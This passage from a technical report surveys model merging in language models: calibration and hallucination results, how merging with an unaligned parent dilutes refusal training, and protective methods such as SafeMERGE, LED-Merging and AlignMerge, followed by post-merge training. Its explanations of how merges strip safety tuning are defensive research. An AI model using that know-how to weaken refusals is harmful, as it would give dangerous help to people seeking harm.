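| Model | MMLU-Pro | ECE | GPQA | ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B base | 42.4 | 0.024 | 34.7 | 0.046 | 19.4 |
| Gemma merge, λ = 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 35.2 | 0.272 | 47.5 |
| Gemma merge, λ = 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 33.1 | 0.471 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B tuned | 39.8 | 0.533 | 33.6 | 0.597 | 77.1 |
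| Llama-3.1-8B base | 32.7 | 0.059 | 31.5 | 0.058 | 7.8 |
| Llama merge, λ = 0.7 | 37.5 | 0.054 | 33.0 | 0.065 | 28.8 |
| Llama merge, λ = 0.9 | 37.7 | 0.064 | 32.4 | 0.080 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B tuned | 37.7 | 0.191 | 29.1 | 0.320 | 73.0 |

The Llama merge with λ = 0.7 was more accurate than both parents on GPQA, and its ECE was about a fifth of the tuned parent's. However, its IFEval score fell from 73.0 to 28.8, which would make it a poor assistant. The Gemma merge with λ = 0.9 followed instructions nearly as well as its parent but was still badly overconfident. In this table, neither family has a setting with both good calibration and good instruction following.

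None of the GPQA accuracy scores is far above random guessing, so none of these models can answer many of the questions reliably. The Llama merge's 1.5-point lead over its base could be chance, because GPQA has only a few hundred questions and 0.7 was the best of nine settings tried on them. The fall in ECE from 0.320 to 0.065 is much too large to be chance.

Some scores also jump oddly near the tuned end of the scale. On Llama, the ECE for GPQA rises by 0.02 between λ = 0 and 0.9, then by 0.24 between 0.9 and 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 8.9% of the hardest MATH problems as a base model, 10.3% at λ = 0.9 and 21.8% when fully tuned. These jumps could come from thresholds in ability, like those in the Qwen3 mixtures of Instruct and Thinking models, or from a difference in prompts. For example, if the merges ran without the tuned model's chat template, that would explain part of their loss in instruction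 following and perhaps part of their gain in calibration.

Hu and colleagues report that merging works better in larger models. In Gemma, the best merge beat the tuned parent on MMLU-Pro by less than a point at 4 billion parameters, but by more than four points at 12 and 27 billion. The larger models' results also depended less on the exact setting, and the best value of λ settled around 0.4 to 0.5. About half of the gain in the larger models only reverses the loss from tuning, since the best merges beat the base models by about two points. Qwen2.5 doesn't show the same steady trend. Its best SLERP merges gained 1.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion.

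The 27B Gemma is perhaps the best compromise. At λ = 0.9 it scored 49.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.8% for the tuned parent, and matched the parent's score on hard maths problems. Its IFEval score fell only from 80.6 to 77.6. Its ECE improved from 0.478 to 0.341, which is still poor.

Temperature scaling is a simpler way to correct overconfidence. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged and would keep the tuned model's instruction following intact. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't make the model more accurate. They add that merging improves output beyond multiple choice. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in groups of people, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base and 18.2 for the tuned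 model. Other papers have started to use merging as a point of comparison, including *EpiCaR* (2026), which trains models to recognise when they are likely to be wrong.

A model pushed beyond full tuning can lose knowledge but stay confident. With twice the normal tuning change, Gemma-3-12B scored 11.6% on MMLU-Pro, barely better than guessing among ten options. Its ECE was 0.672, so its average confidence was probably still about 79%, and a user could easily mistake it for a knowledgeable model.

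### Whether an untuned merge is less truthful

In these experiments, mixing untuned weights into a tuned model often raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions and nearly always reduced overconfidence. A merge without alignment is therefore not necessarily less truthful. A merge that dilutes tuning may retain most of its parents' knowledge, and its confidence may better match its accuracy.

However, users don't see the probabilities behind a written answer. Suppose a well-calibrated merge gives the correct opening date for the library a probability of 30%. If it samples a date from its probabilities, it will still write a wrong one 70% of the time, in the same fluent prose as the right one. Kalai and colleagues' bound describes this situation, in which a calibrated model that always answers has to make errors.

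Whether the merge is an improvement depends on how people use it. Better calibration would directly help software that reads the probabilities, which could send uncertain answers to a human or look them up. It would help a chat user only if the model expressed low confidence in words such as "I'm not sure". Models usually learn to do this through tuning, so a base-heavy merge may rarely do it. A base-heavy merge can mislead a user by writing whatever continuation seems plausible, and a tuned model can do so by presenting a guess as settled.

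Hu and colleagues' benchmarks can't settle the question, because they mostly test whether a model picks the right option, gives the exact final answer or follows a format. According to Kalai and colleagues' review of popular tests, none of the five benchmarks gives credit for "I don't know". Merging could make a model start or stop inventing references in its essays without changing these scores.

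### Hallucination tests on merged models

Two studies measured hallucination in merged models more directly, and their results differ on whether merging makes it worse. In *MergeHEIR*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) merged versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. The parent models specialised in charts, geometry, reading text in images and answering questions about pictures. They then used the AMBER benchmark to measure how often the models described things that weren't in an image.

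All eight merging methods produced a higher hallucination rate than the parents' average, at both model sizes. The mean rate rose from 33.5 to 54.4 in the 3B model, and from 20.8 to 25.4 in the 7B model. Every parent used the same image encoder, which stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so merging can't have damaged it. Li and colleagues think merging disrupted how the language layers use the encoder's output. This is similar to the damaged-knowledge case, except that the fact the model misses is in the image.

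Response length might explain part of the increase. AMBER's rate is the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't there, so a longer description has more chances to fail. Parents trained on charts and short questions may have become terse, and a merge that moved back towards the original model's longer style would look worse without making more errors per object. Preference training aimed at hallucination, applied after the merge, reduced the rate for the 3B task arithmetic merge from 59.2 to 20.9, well below the parents' average.

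Text-only merges did better in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The team trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on preference data for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination of these, then merged the versions with 13 methods. They measured honesty on HaluEval-Wild, a hallucination test based on difficult questions from real users, where higher scores are better.

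| Model | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Parent trained for honesty | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Parent trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Average of all five parents | 54.7 | 59.3 |
| Linear average | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| TIES | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Model Stock | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Breadcrumbs | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| RESM, the team's own method | 58.2 | 61.5 |

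On Llama, 12 of the 13 merges scored above the original instruct model, and seven scored above the best parent. On Mistral, every merge scored below the original, and the best was more than three points behind the parent trained for honesty. Across both families, 19 of the 26 merges did better than the average of their parents, while all of Li's merges did worse than the average of theirs. So merging doesn't always increase hallucination, and the increase in Li's models may be specific to images or to parents with very different specialties.

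A merged model may take on some of its parents' faults, so the parents' scores matter as much as its own. Preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness cut Mistral's honesty score by almost twelve points, while the same kind of data raised Llama's by one. So alignment training can make a model more prone to hallucination, depending on the data and the starting model. The study used only parents that came from instruction-tuned models, so it provides no evidence about merges of untuned ones.

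None of these three studies tested its merges on SimpleQA, which would help tell the causes apart because it counts correct answers, errors and unattempted questions separately. A merge with fewer correct answers and more errors than its parents has probably lost knowledge and is guessing instead. A merge with as many correct answers as its parents but more errors has more likely stopped declining questions it can't answer, and further tuning would have a good chance of fixing that.

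## What merging does to safety training, and merging methods that protect it

A model also learns through training to refuse dangerous requests, so a merge can weaken its refusals just as it can weaken other skills, such as maths, and lead to wrong answers. A merged model that refuses less often may give correct answers to people who want to cause harm.

### How an unaligned parent dilutes refusal

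A refusal often depends on the first few words of the reply. Suppose that when a user asks for help with a crime, the aligned parent scores "Sorry" 3 points higher than "Sure" as the first word, while the unaligned parent scores "Sure" 4 points higher. If an equal merge roughly averaged these scores, "Sure" would lead by half a point and the merged model would comply. With 60% of the weight on the aligned parent, "Sorry" would lead by 0.2 points and the model would refuse.

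For a more blatantly harmful request, the aligned parent might score "Sorry" 8 points ahead, and even the equal merge would refuse. A merged model may therefore begin to answer subtler harmful requests while still refusing blatant ones.

Safety training may be easy to dilute because it changes the weights so little. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that it makes a small but highly structured change, which barely affects ordinary requests and steers harmful ones towards a refusal. A specialist model's larger changes could outweigh it in a merge. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the refusal parent had the larger changes, and the merged models kept refusal but lost the ability to rate harm.

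The choice of starting point matters too. Some recipes start from an aligned instruct model and add a specialist's task vector to it. If the specialist descends from the pretrained base model rather than from the instruct model, that vector is

θ_specialist − θ_instruct = τ_specialist − τ_instruct

where each τ is a change from the base model. The vector contains the instruct model's tuning, including its safety training, with a minus sign. In the running example the instruct weight is 0.62 and the maths weight is 0.46, so the vector is −0.16. Only −0.04 of this comes from maths training, and the other −0.12 undoes the instruct model's tuning. Adding half the vector removes half of that tuning, and adding all of it just reproduces the maths specialist.

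### The first systematic study

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) carried out what they believe was the first study of safety in merged models. They gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe or unsafe. A model's safety score is the percentage of its answers labelled safe.

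They merged two pairs of models, each with a well-aligned general model and a much less safe specialist. One pair was Mistral 7B Instruct and MAmmoTH-2 7B, a science and maths model. The other was Llama 3 8B Instruct and OpenBioLLM 8B, a biomedical model. In both cases they measured task vectors from the general model, so the subtraction described above may have removed some of that model's safety training.

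To choose the merge settings, Hammoud and colleagues ran a grid search over a fixed set of values and kept the merge with the highest accuracy on specialist tasks. They also used the evolutionary search from the Akiba study, and LM-Cocktail, which gives more weight to the models that best predict a set of example answers. They ran these two methods with specialist examples alone, then with safety examples added.

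| Model | Safety, Mistral pair | Science | Safety, Llama pair | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, evolved on specialist data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, evolved on both kinds | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
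| SLERP, evolved on specialist data | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| SLERP, evolved on both kinds | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |
| LM-Cocktail, specialist data | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| LM-Cocktail, both kinds | 74.4 | 53.2 | 94.1 | 74.0 |

Every merge was less safe than its general parent, although most were more accurate than the specialist. Adding safety data improved safety in every case and had little effect on accuracy. With Llama, it brought the TIES merge within two points of the general parent. With Mistral, the best merge in the study, which used DARE with TIES, scored 78.3 and still gave unsafe answers to about 22% of the prompts, compared with 8.5% for Mistral itself.

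The grid search makes ordinary merging look somewhat worse than it has to be. Hammoud and colleagues picked the most accurate merge without considering safety, so they may have passed over one that was much safer and almost as accurate.

Some merges were even less safe than their weaker parent. In the Mistral pair, the TIES merge evolved on specialist data scored 61.6 for safety and the equivalent DARE merge 60.6, while MAmmoTH scored 64.8. Adding WizardMath, which scored 80.0, as a third parent made the gap much larger. Merges evolved on specialist data alone then scored 49.1 with TIES and 48.3 with DARE and TIES. Adding safety data to the search raised these scores to 76.6 and 81.1.

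Hammoud and colleagues found the same problem in a public merge, *mistral-megamerge-dare-7b*, which users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Its seven parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0, but the merge scored 53.0. Dilution alone can't explain a score lower than every parent's. The merge may have disrupted refusal, as other merges disrupt reasoning, or it may have combined one parent's willingness to answer with another's greater ability to answer.

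### Choosing merge weights with safety data

The study's remedy treats refusal as one more skill for the merge to keep. It has two stages, generating data and then using it to choose the merge weights:

1. An uncensored model writes harmful questions. The aligned parents might refuse to write them.
2. All the parents answer each question, and Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals. The team keeps one refusal at random, or discards the question if no parent refused.
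3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them.
4. The search builds merged models with different settings and keeps the one that best predicts both the refusals and the specialist answers.

For the evolutionary search, the quantity to minimise is

E = E_safety + α·E_specialist

where each E is the average prediction error on one kind of data. Hammoud and colleagues used 1,000 examples of each kind and set α to 0.3. In the Llama pair, raising α to 1 lowered safety from 96.0 to 88.9 without improving accuracy. Setting it to zero, so that the search used only refusals, still gave competitive accuracy. Perhaps the search mainly needed to find the right share of the aligned parent, and refusals were enough for that.

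The remaining tests suggest that differences of two or three points mean little. Safety was 95.6 with 200 examples of each kind, 93.0 with 500 and 96.0 with 1,000. Doubling the number of search steps to 200 raised safety to 97.3 but lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 72.2. With 300 steps, safety was back to 96.3.

The quality of the specialist data mattered more. When the search used no safety data, replacing the generated biomedical questions with real ones raised the merge's safety score from 79.8 to 89.7. So the generated questions caused some of the damage that the safety data repaired. With both real questions and safety data, the score was 96.2.

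Each evolutionary merge took about 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The method changes only the merge settings, so at least one parent model must already refuse harmful requests well. All the parents must also share an architecture and a chat template.

Hammoud and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and the search rewards imitating refusals. The specialist examples discourage refusing ordinary questions, but none of them is a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal over-refusal either.

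### Whether safe parents can make an unsafe merge

In December 2025, Roy and colleagues cited the Hammoud study for the claim that merged models can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe". The study doesn't support this. Hammoud and colleagues wrote that a merge can be misaligned even if *some* of its parents are aligned, and every group they tested included a parent with a safety score of 65 or lower. Roy and colleagues also attribute to the study a test of Fisher-weighted averaging and findings about jailbreaks, toxicity and perplexity, none of which it contains.

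Roy's experiments don't test the stronger claim, because the specialists they merged gave toxic responses 24 to 26% of the time. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to requests from the HarmBench benchmark. WizardLM-13B did so 28.3% of the time and a coding model 15.5%. Merging them with task arithmetic, TIES or Breadcrumbs, which also discards the largest changes, gave rates of 37 to 38%. For two Mistral models with rates of 54.8% and 46.0%, the same methods gave rates of 55.8 to 63.8%.

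These merges were less safe than both parents, so a merge needn't fall between its parents in safety. But the parents were not especially safe to begin with, so the results don't show what happens when every parent reliably refuses harmful requests.

However, a study from August 2026 found that merges of models fine-tuned from an aligned ancestor still refused plain harmful requests. This is easy to explain if the merge combines changes relative to that ancestor, because the safety training is then part of θ₀ and isn't scaled down. Safety training can also weaken the most before a model stops refusing obvious requests, so the finding may not extend to subtler ones.

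Ordinary fine-tuning can erode a model's safety before anyone merges it, so the parents of a merge may not be aligned even if their common ancestor was. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless school maths problems, and its rate of unsafe answers to direct harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. If two specialists have both become less safe in this way, a merge of them will inherit a weakness that neither the ancestor's reputation nor the specialists' maths scores would reveal.

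Strong evidence supports the claim that an unaligned parent can make a merged model unsafe. It is plausible but unproven that merging only safe parents can also produce an unsafe model. Developers would need to measure each parent's safety directly to know whether they are merging an unaligned one.

### Whether the base model sets a safety floor

Hu and colleagues merged tuned models with the base models they were tuned from to reduce overconfidence. They argue that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model. Intuitively, a base model has no safety training to lose, so adding some of an aligned model should only help.

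This holds only if safety never falls below the base model's level between the two. Several merges in the Hammoud and Ma studies were less safe than either parent. They don't refute the argument, because they combined separately tuned models, which are usually less compatible than a model and its own base. But merging closely related models can also give a result worse than both parents. The mixtures of Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models followed instructions less well than either parent at intermediate settings.

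A merge can also be more dangerous than its base model because it is better at answering. A base model asked for dangerous instructions may ramble or produce more questions. In the Cambridge team's Gemma experiment, an equal merge followed instructions much better than the base did. Refusal might not recover at the same rate as instruction following.

In an invented example with 100 harmful requests, the base model gives usable help with 30 and goes off topic on the rest, while the tuned model helps with 5 and refuses the others. A merged model might understand 80 of the requests and refuse only 30 of those, leaving 50 harmful answers. It would refuse far more often than the base model and still give more harmful help. The base model's low refusal rate therefore doesn't show how much harm it can do.

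Even if the floor exists, it is low. It bears on whether releasing a merge adds to the danger from a base model that anyone can already download. But a company that replaces its aligned chat model with the merge needs to know how much safety it loses, which the argument doesn't show.

### Repairing only the layers that drifted

SafeMERGE restores safety to a single fine-tuned model by merging some of its layers with those of a safer one. It could therefore repair a specialist before that specialist goes into a larger merge. Djuhera and colleagues designed it for models fine-tuned with LoRA's small set of added weights. It works as follows:

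1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the original chat model on harmful requests paired with safe replies. This produces the safe model.
2. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference, V, stands for the direction of alignment.
3. Take the specialist's change in that layer, Δ, and project it towards V. Compute the cosine similarity between Δ and its projection.
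4. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, replace Δ with a blend of Δ and the safe model's change. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

In symbols, the similarity and the blend are

ρ = cos(Δ, CΔ), with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

Δ_merged = αΔ + (1 − α)Δ_safe

Suppose a change has only two components, (3, 4), and alignment lies entirely along the first. The projection is (3, 0), and the cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. That is below 0.7, so the method blends the layer. If the safe model's change is (5, 0) and α is 0.8, the result is (3.4, 3.2), which has a similarity of 0.73. A change of (4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.8, so the method would leave it unchanged.

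V includes every difference between the chat model and its base, such as answer format, tone and refusal. A low similarity therefore shows that a layer has moved away from the chat model's tuning in general. Djuhera and colleagues checked this for Qwen2 by defining V with a model tuned specifically for safety, and mostly the same layers failed the test.

The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. "Unsafe" is the percentage of answers to direct harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

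| Version | Llama 2 7B, unsafe | GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe | GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5.0 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 73.8 | 14.2 | 54.6 |
| Tuned on maths | 27.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 78.2 | 22.1 | 77.0 |
| Tuned on maths with safety examples | 7.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Merged with its earlier weights | 9.5 | 25.9 | 13.5 | 77.1 | 17.7 | 65.7 |
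| SafeMERGE | 7.5 | 27.0 | 8.8 | 78.5 | 10.1 | 78.4 |

SafeMERGE removed most of the added harm and kept nearly all of the maths skill. The merged Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models were safer than the original chat models because the safe model had received additional safety training. SafeMERGE blended 28 of the 64 adapted layers in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in Qwen2.5. Blending as few as eight layers reduced harm substantially.

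The test for drift has to measure direction. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers only by how far they had moved, Llama 3.1's GSM8K score fell to 42.1 and its unsafe rate was still 17.4%. Among the blending methods, DARE worked about as well as a linear blend, but TIES often moved the model back towards its original skill level and made it less safe than the linear blend did.

The advantage is smaller on Llama 2. After training on biomedical questions, SafeMERGE had an unsafe rate of 8.1%, compared with 5.8% for RESTA, a rival method that subtracts the changes a model learns from harmful data. But RESTA answered only 57.1% of the biomedical questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for SafeMERGE. Mixing up to 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data was also a strong alternative, and is simpler for anyone who controls the fine-tuning.

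The merge takes little compute because it needs no further training and handles only the LoRA weights, about 0.5 to 1% of the model. It can run on an ordinary processor. Most of the work is in training the safe model, which took at most 2,500 examples. Developers can reuse that model for other specialists with the same ancestor.

Djuhera and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same prompts they used for the final scores. They repeated the procedure for Llama 3.1 with separate prompts for tuning and testing, and reported consistent results. They did not test jailbreaks or over-refusal. IFEval and MMLU scores hardly changed, so the repaired models hadn't started refusing ordinary requests in large numbers. However, these benchmarks contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

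Farn and colleagues proposed a simpler repair, shown in the fourth row of the table, which merges a fine-tuned model with its weights from before the fine-tuning. Averaging the two equally should undo about half of the damage to safety. The method needs no safety data and no third model, but it also weakens the new skill, and Qwen2.5 lost about half of its gain in maths. The earlier model must also be safe, and Djuhera and colleagues point out that Mistral 7B Instruct is not.

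### Separating safety weights from skill weights

LED-Merging is a method for combining several models that is meant to keep safety and other skills in different weights. Ma and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety in Llama 3 8B overlap considerably with those most important for maths and code, especially in the attention layers. An ordinary merge can therefore overwrite safety with maths or code skills, or the reverse.

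The name stands for "location, election, disjoint". For each parent, the method needs a set of example questions and answers in the skill that parent contributes:

1. Location. Run the examples through both the parent and the common ancestor. Score each weight by multiplying its value by the slope of the loss at that weight, ignoring the sign. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
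2. Election. Keep the positions that score highly in both models.
3. Disjoint merging. Drop any position elected for more than one parent, then add the remaining changes to the ancestor.

Suppose weights 2, 3, 6 and 8 matter most for safety in the safe parent, and weights 1, 2, 3 and 6 in the ancestor. The safe parent's elected positions are the ones in both lists: 2, 3 and 6. If the maths parent's elected positions are 3, 5 and 9, the two parents overlap at position 3, so the merge keeps the ancestor's value there. It takes the safe parent's changes at 2 and 6, and the maths parent's at 5 and 9. TIES would have used the size of the changes to resolve the conflict at position 3.

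The table shows results for a merge of three models descended from Llama 3 8B. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. MBPP tests how well a model writes short Python programs.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (parent) | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths parent | 42.0 | 50.6 | 79.0 | not given |
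| Coding parent | 61.3 | 90.4 | not given | 33.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging was the safest merge and slightly safer than Llama 3 Instruct. Model Stock, which averages weights layer by layer, was nearly as safe on HarmBench and slightly better at maths and code. All the merges lost much of the maths ability that two of the parents shared. According to the study's abstract, LED-Merging preserves 95% of utility, with a GSM8K score of 52.4 as an example, but that is only 66% of the maths parent's score. Llama 3 Instruct's score of 1.0 on MBPP is implausibly low, probably because its answers were in the wrong format.

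The Mistral merge shows the trade-off more starkly. LED-Merging cut the HarmBench rate to 16.0%, far below both parents. But it scored only 50.3 on GSM8K, about the same as the general parent (50.2) and well below the maths parent (75.4). The disjoint step both protected safety and removed the maths gain. Without it, GSM8K rose to 72.9, but the HarmBench rate rose to 63.0%.

Using importance scores from both the fine-tuned models and their ancestor also mattered. The HarmBench rate was 58.0% with the fine-tuned models' scores alone and 35.3% with the ancestor's alone. Developers can shift the balance by changing how many candidate weights each parent contributes. Keeping only a tenth of the general model's candidates lowered the HarmBench rate to 7.8%, but the GSM8K score fell to 42.4.

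The merge is surprisingly much safer than either of the two quite unsafe models it combines. Isolating the safety changes may let them work without interference. The merge may also refuse too much, or have become worse at answering anything. Ma and colleagues saw other merges become worse at answering, and left out those merges' safety scores. One such model replied to a harmful request by repeating its system prompt, then adding that it didn't understand. They did not measure over-refusal, so their results don't show whether the merge is properly cautious or just reluctant to answer in general.

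LED-Merging doesn't train any weights, but it does compute gradients for every parent and the ancestor, which takes much more memory than averaging weights. Ma and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but give no run times.

### Limiting movement in directions that affect alignment

AlignMerge, from Roy and colleagues, starts from an aligned ancestor and lets the merge move freely in most directions, but penalises movement in the directions that most affect safety. To find those directions, it calculates Fisher information on safety prompts. This measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities for those prompts.

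Write δ for the merged model's total change from the ancestor, and Δₖ for the change in parent k. The method minimises

Σ wₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖² + a‖Pδ‖² + b[max(0, A_min − A)]²

The three terms do different jobs:

1. The first term keeps the merge close to its parents, with more weight wₖ for better-aligned ones. It measures distance by the effect on outputs, so a change in a sensitive weight counts for more.
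2. The second term penalises movement along the safety-sensitive directions, which P picks out.
3. The third term applies only if the merge's alignment score A falls below a minimum.

The effect of the second term is easiest to see in one direction at a time. If the parents' average change there is d, the general sensitivity is g and the safety sensitivity is f, the best value is

δ = g·d/(g + a·f)

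as long as the third term isn't active. Let d be 0.10, with g and a both equal to 1. In a direction with no effect on safety, f is 0 and the merge takes the full 0.10. Where f is 4, it takes only 0.02. The method thus reduces a specialist's changes most where they would do the most damage to safety, even if maths also depends on them.

Roy and colleagues illustrate the third term with an ancestor whose alignment score is 0.90. The minimum for the merged model is 95% of that, or 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 gets no penalty, and one that scores 0.84 gets a small one. The score is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe prompts separate into clusters.

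Roy and colleagues merged an instruct model, a safety-trained model and specialists in five model families. The table shows their Llama 3 8B results.

| Model | Toxic responses (%) | Instruction following | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct ancestor | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Safety-trained parent | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| Better specialist | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
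| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| TIES | 17.6 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| Layer-by-layer repair | 11.8 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Merge weights chosen with safety data | 10.5 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 80.3 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

AlignMerge had the lowest toxicity of any merge and stayed within about a point of the better specialist on all three measures of ability. It did not quite match that specialist, although the abstract claims it did, and it was still more toxic than the safety-trained parent. Across the other four model families, its toxicity averaged 8.9%, compared with 23.4% for plain averaging. Both safety terms helped lower toxicity. In the Llama merge, toxicity was 14.7% without the penalty on sensitive directions and 13.9% without the minimum alignment score.

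The comparison with earlier methods is less certain. Roy and colleagues say that SafeMERGE compares the specialist's change with the safety model's change in each layer and chooses one of them. The published method tests the specialist's change against the difference between the chat and base models, then blends. Roy and colleagues also say that Hammoud's remedy fits merge weights to safety data, but they don't mention that half the data was specialist data. If they ran the versions they describe, the rows for layer-by-layer repair (SafeMERGE) and data-chosen merge weights (Hammoud) may understate how well the original methods work.

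AlignMerge also requires more models and computation than the other methods. It assumes an aligned ancestor, and the experiments added a parent with special safety training. It must also compute gradients on safety prompts and check the alignment score as the merge changes. The full Fisher matrix for eight billion weights would have about 64 billion billion entries, so the method keeps only the most safety-sensitive directions, and its penalty does not cover harmful changes outside them.

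The mathematics assumes small changes from the ancestor, so it is least reliable for specialists with long additional training, which are also the most likely to damage a merge. Roy and colleagues call alignment a hard invariant of their method, but both safety terms are penalties that a large enough gain in skill could outweigh. They report that the Llama merge fell below the minimum alignment score in 3.2% of cases, down from 27.6% for plain averaging.

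AlignMerge scored 81.5 on helpfulness, compared with 75.4 for the safety-trained parent, which is a modest sign that it didn't gain safety by refusing everything. The main results don't report how many harmless requests it refused, so it could still tend to refuse borderline but legitimate questions despite the higher average.

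## Training a model after it has been merged

Protective merging methods are designed to limit damage during the merge. Developers can also train the merged model afterwards, but this uses some of the resources that merging saves.

Continued pretraining trains the merged model to predict ordinary text, which can get mismatched layers to work together. Instruction tuning can make the model's format and behaviour consistent. Preference training and reinforcement learning change which of several possible responses the model is most likely to give.

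### Continued pretraining for stacked layers

SOLAR 10.7B, which the Korean company Upstage released in December 2023, is a well-known stack that needed further pretraining. Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model with the weights of Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined the remaining 24 layers of each into a 48-layer model. At the join, layer 24 feeds into a copy of layer 9, which had been trained on the output of layer 8. The stack initially performed worse than the original model, but it recovered quickly with continued pretraining, which Upstage followed with instruction tuning and preference training.

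Pretraining can repair a join because each wrong prediction produces a gradient for every layer, so the layers on both sides adjust to each other. Some mismatches may need little adjustment. Song and Zheng describe earlier work which found that apparent barriers between two networks often came from differences in the statistics of their internal signals, and that renormalising those signals reconnected the networks. If the two sides of a join compute unrelated features, training has to change much more.

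SOLAR clearly worked after instruction tuning. *Aloe* (Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2024), a study of medical models, reports that the tuned version averaged 64.3 on medical exam questions, compared with 62.1 for Mistral 7B. On TruthfulQA it scored 70.8, the highest of 16 models, while Mistral scored 42.6. The TruthfulQA gain probably comes more from SOLAR's later tuning than from its extra layers, since the Mistral model in the comparison had only been pretrained.

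Continued pretraining can weaken a chat model's ability to answer requests, as it probably did in Huang and colleagues' Chinese experiment. It therefore makes sense to finish any continued pretraining before instruction tuning.

### Instruction tuning and the Command A recipe

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how a Canadian company built merging into the training of a commercial model. Command A has 111 billion parameters, far more than most merges in published studies. After pretraining, the recipe runs as follows:

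1. Train one general model to follow instructions.
2. Fine-tune six copies as experts in code, safety, maths, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved text.
3. Merge the six by linear averaging.
4. Train six new experts from the merged model, using preferences or rewards suited to each field.
5. Merge those six.
6. "Polish" the result with supervised tuning, then alternate between two kinds of preference learning until human ratings stop improving.

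Polishing is meant to fix faults introduced by merging and to align the model with human preferences. Its supervised stage generates four candidate responses to each prompt. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, ranks them, and Command A then trains on the highest-ranked one.

This kind of training works best on abilities that the merged model still has. Suppose the merged model writes the four candidates itself, and half of its answers are in a clean format. The chance that at least one of the four is clean is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, so nearly every prompt provides a good example. If the model solves a type of maths problem only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one correct candidate is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. On the other 92% of prompts, even the answer that the reward model scores highest is wrong. Restoring a lost skill therefore usually requires correct solutions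 from another source.

Supervised tuning is well suited to fixing formatting errors because it trains the model on every token of the response. These tokens normally include the end-of-turn marker, so the examples show the model where to stop as well as what to write.

Cohere also tried to prevent such faults before merging. Some experts used special tokens, such as those for calling tools, that other experts had never trained on. It helped to take those tokens' weights only from the experts that had trained on them, but starting every expert from the same instruction-tuned model worked much better. The team found that small differences in style or formatting between experts' shared training data could make one expert interfere with another. They also added a little data from other fields to each expert's training. They concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than each one's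 peak performance.

Narrow training data could damage a merged model's other abilities, as it did with individual parents in the Akiba study.

### Preference training

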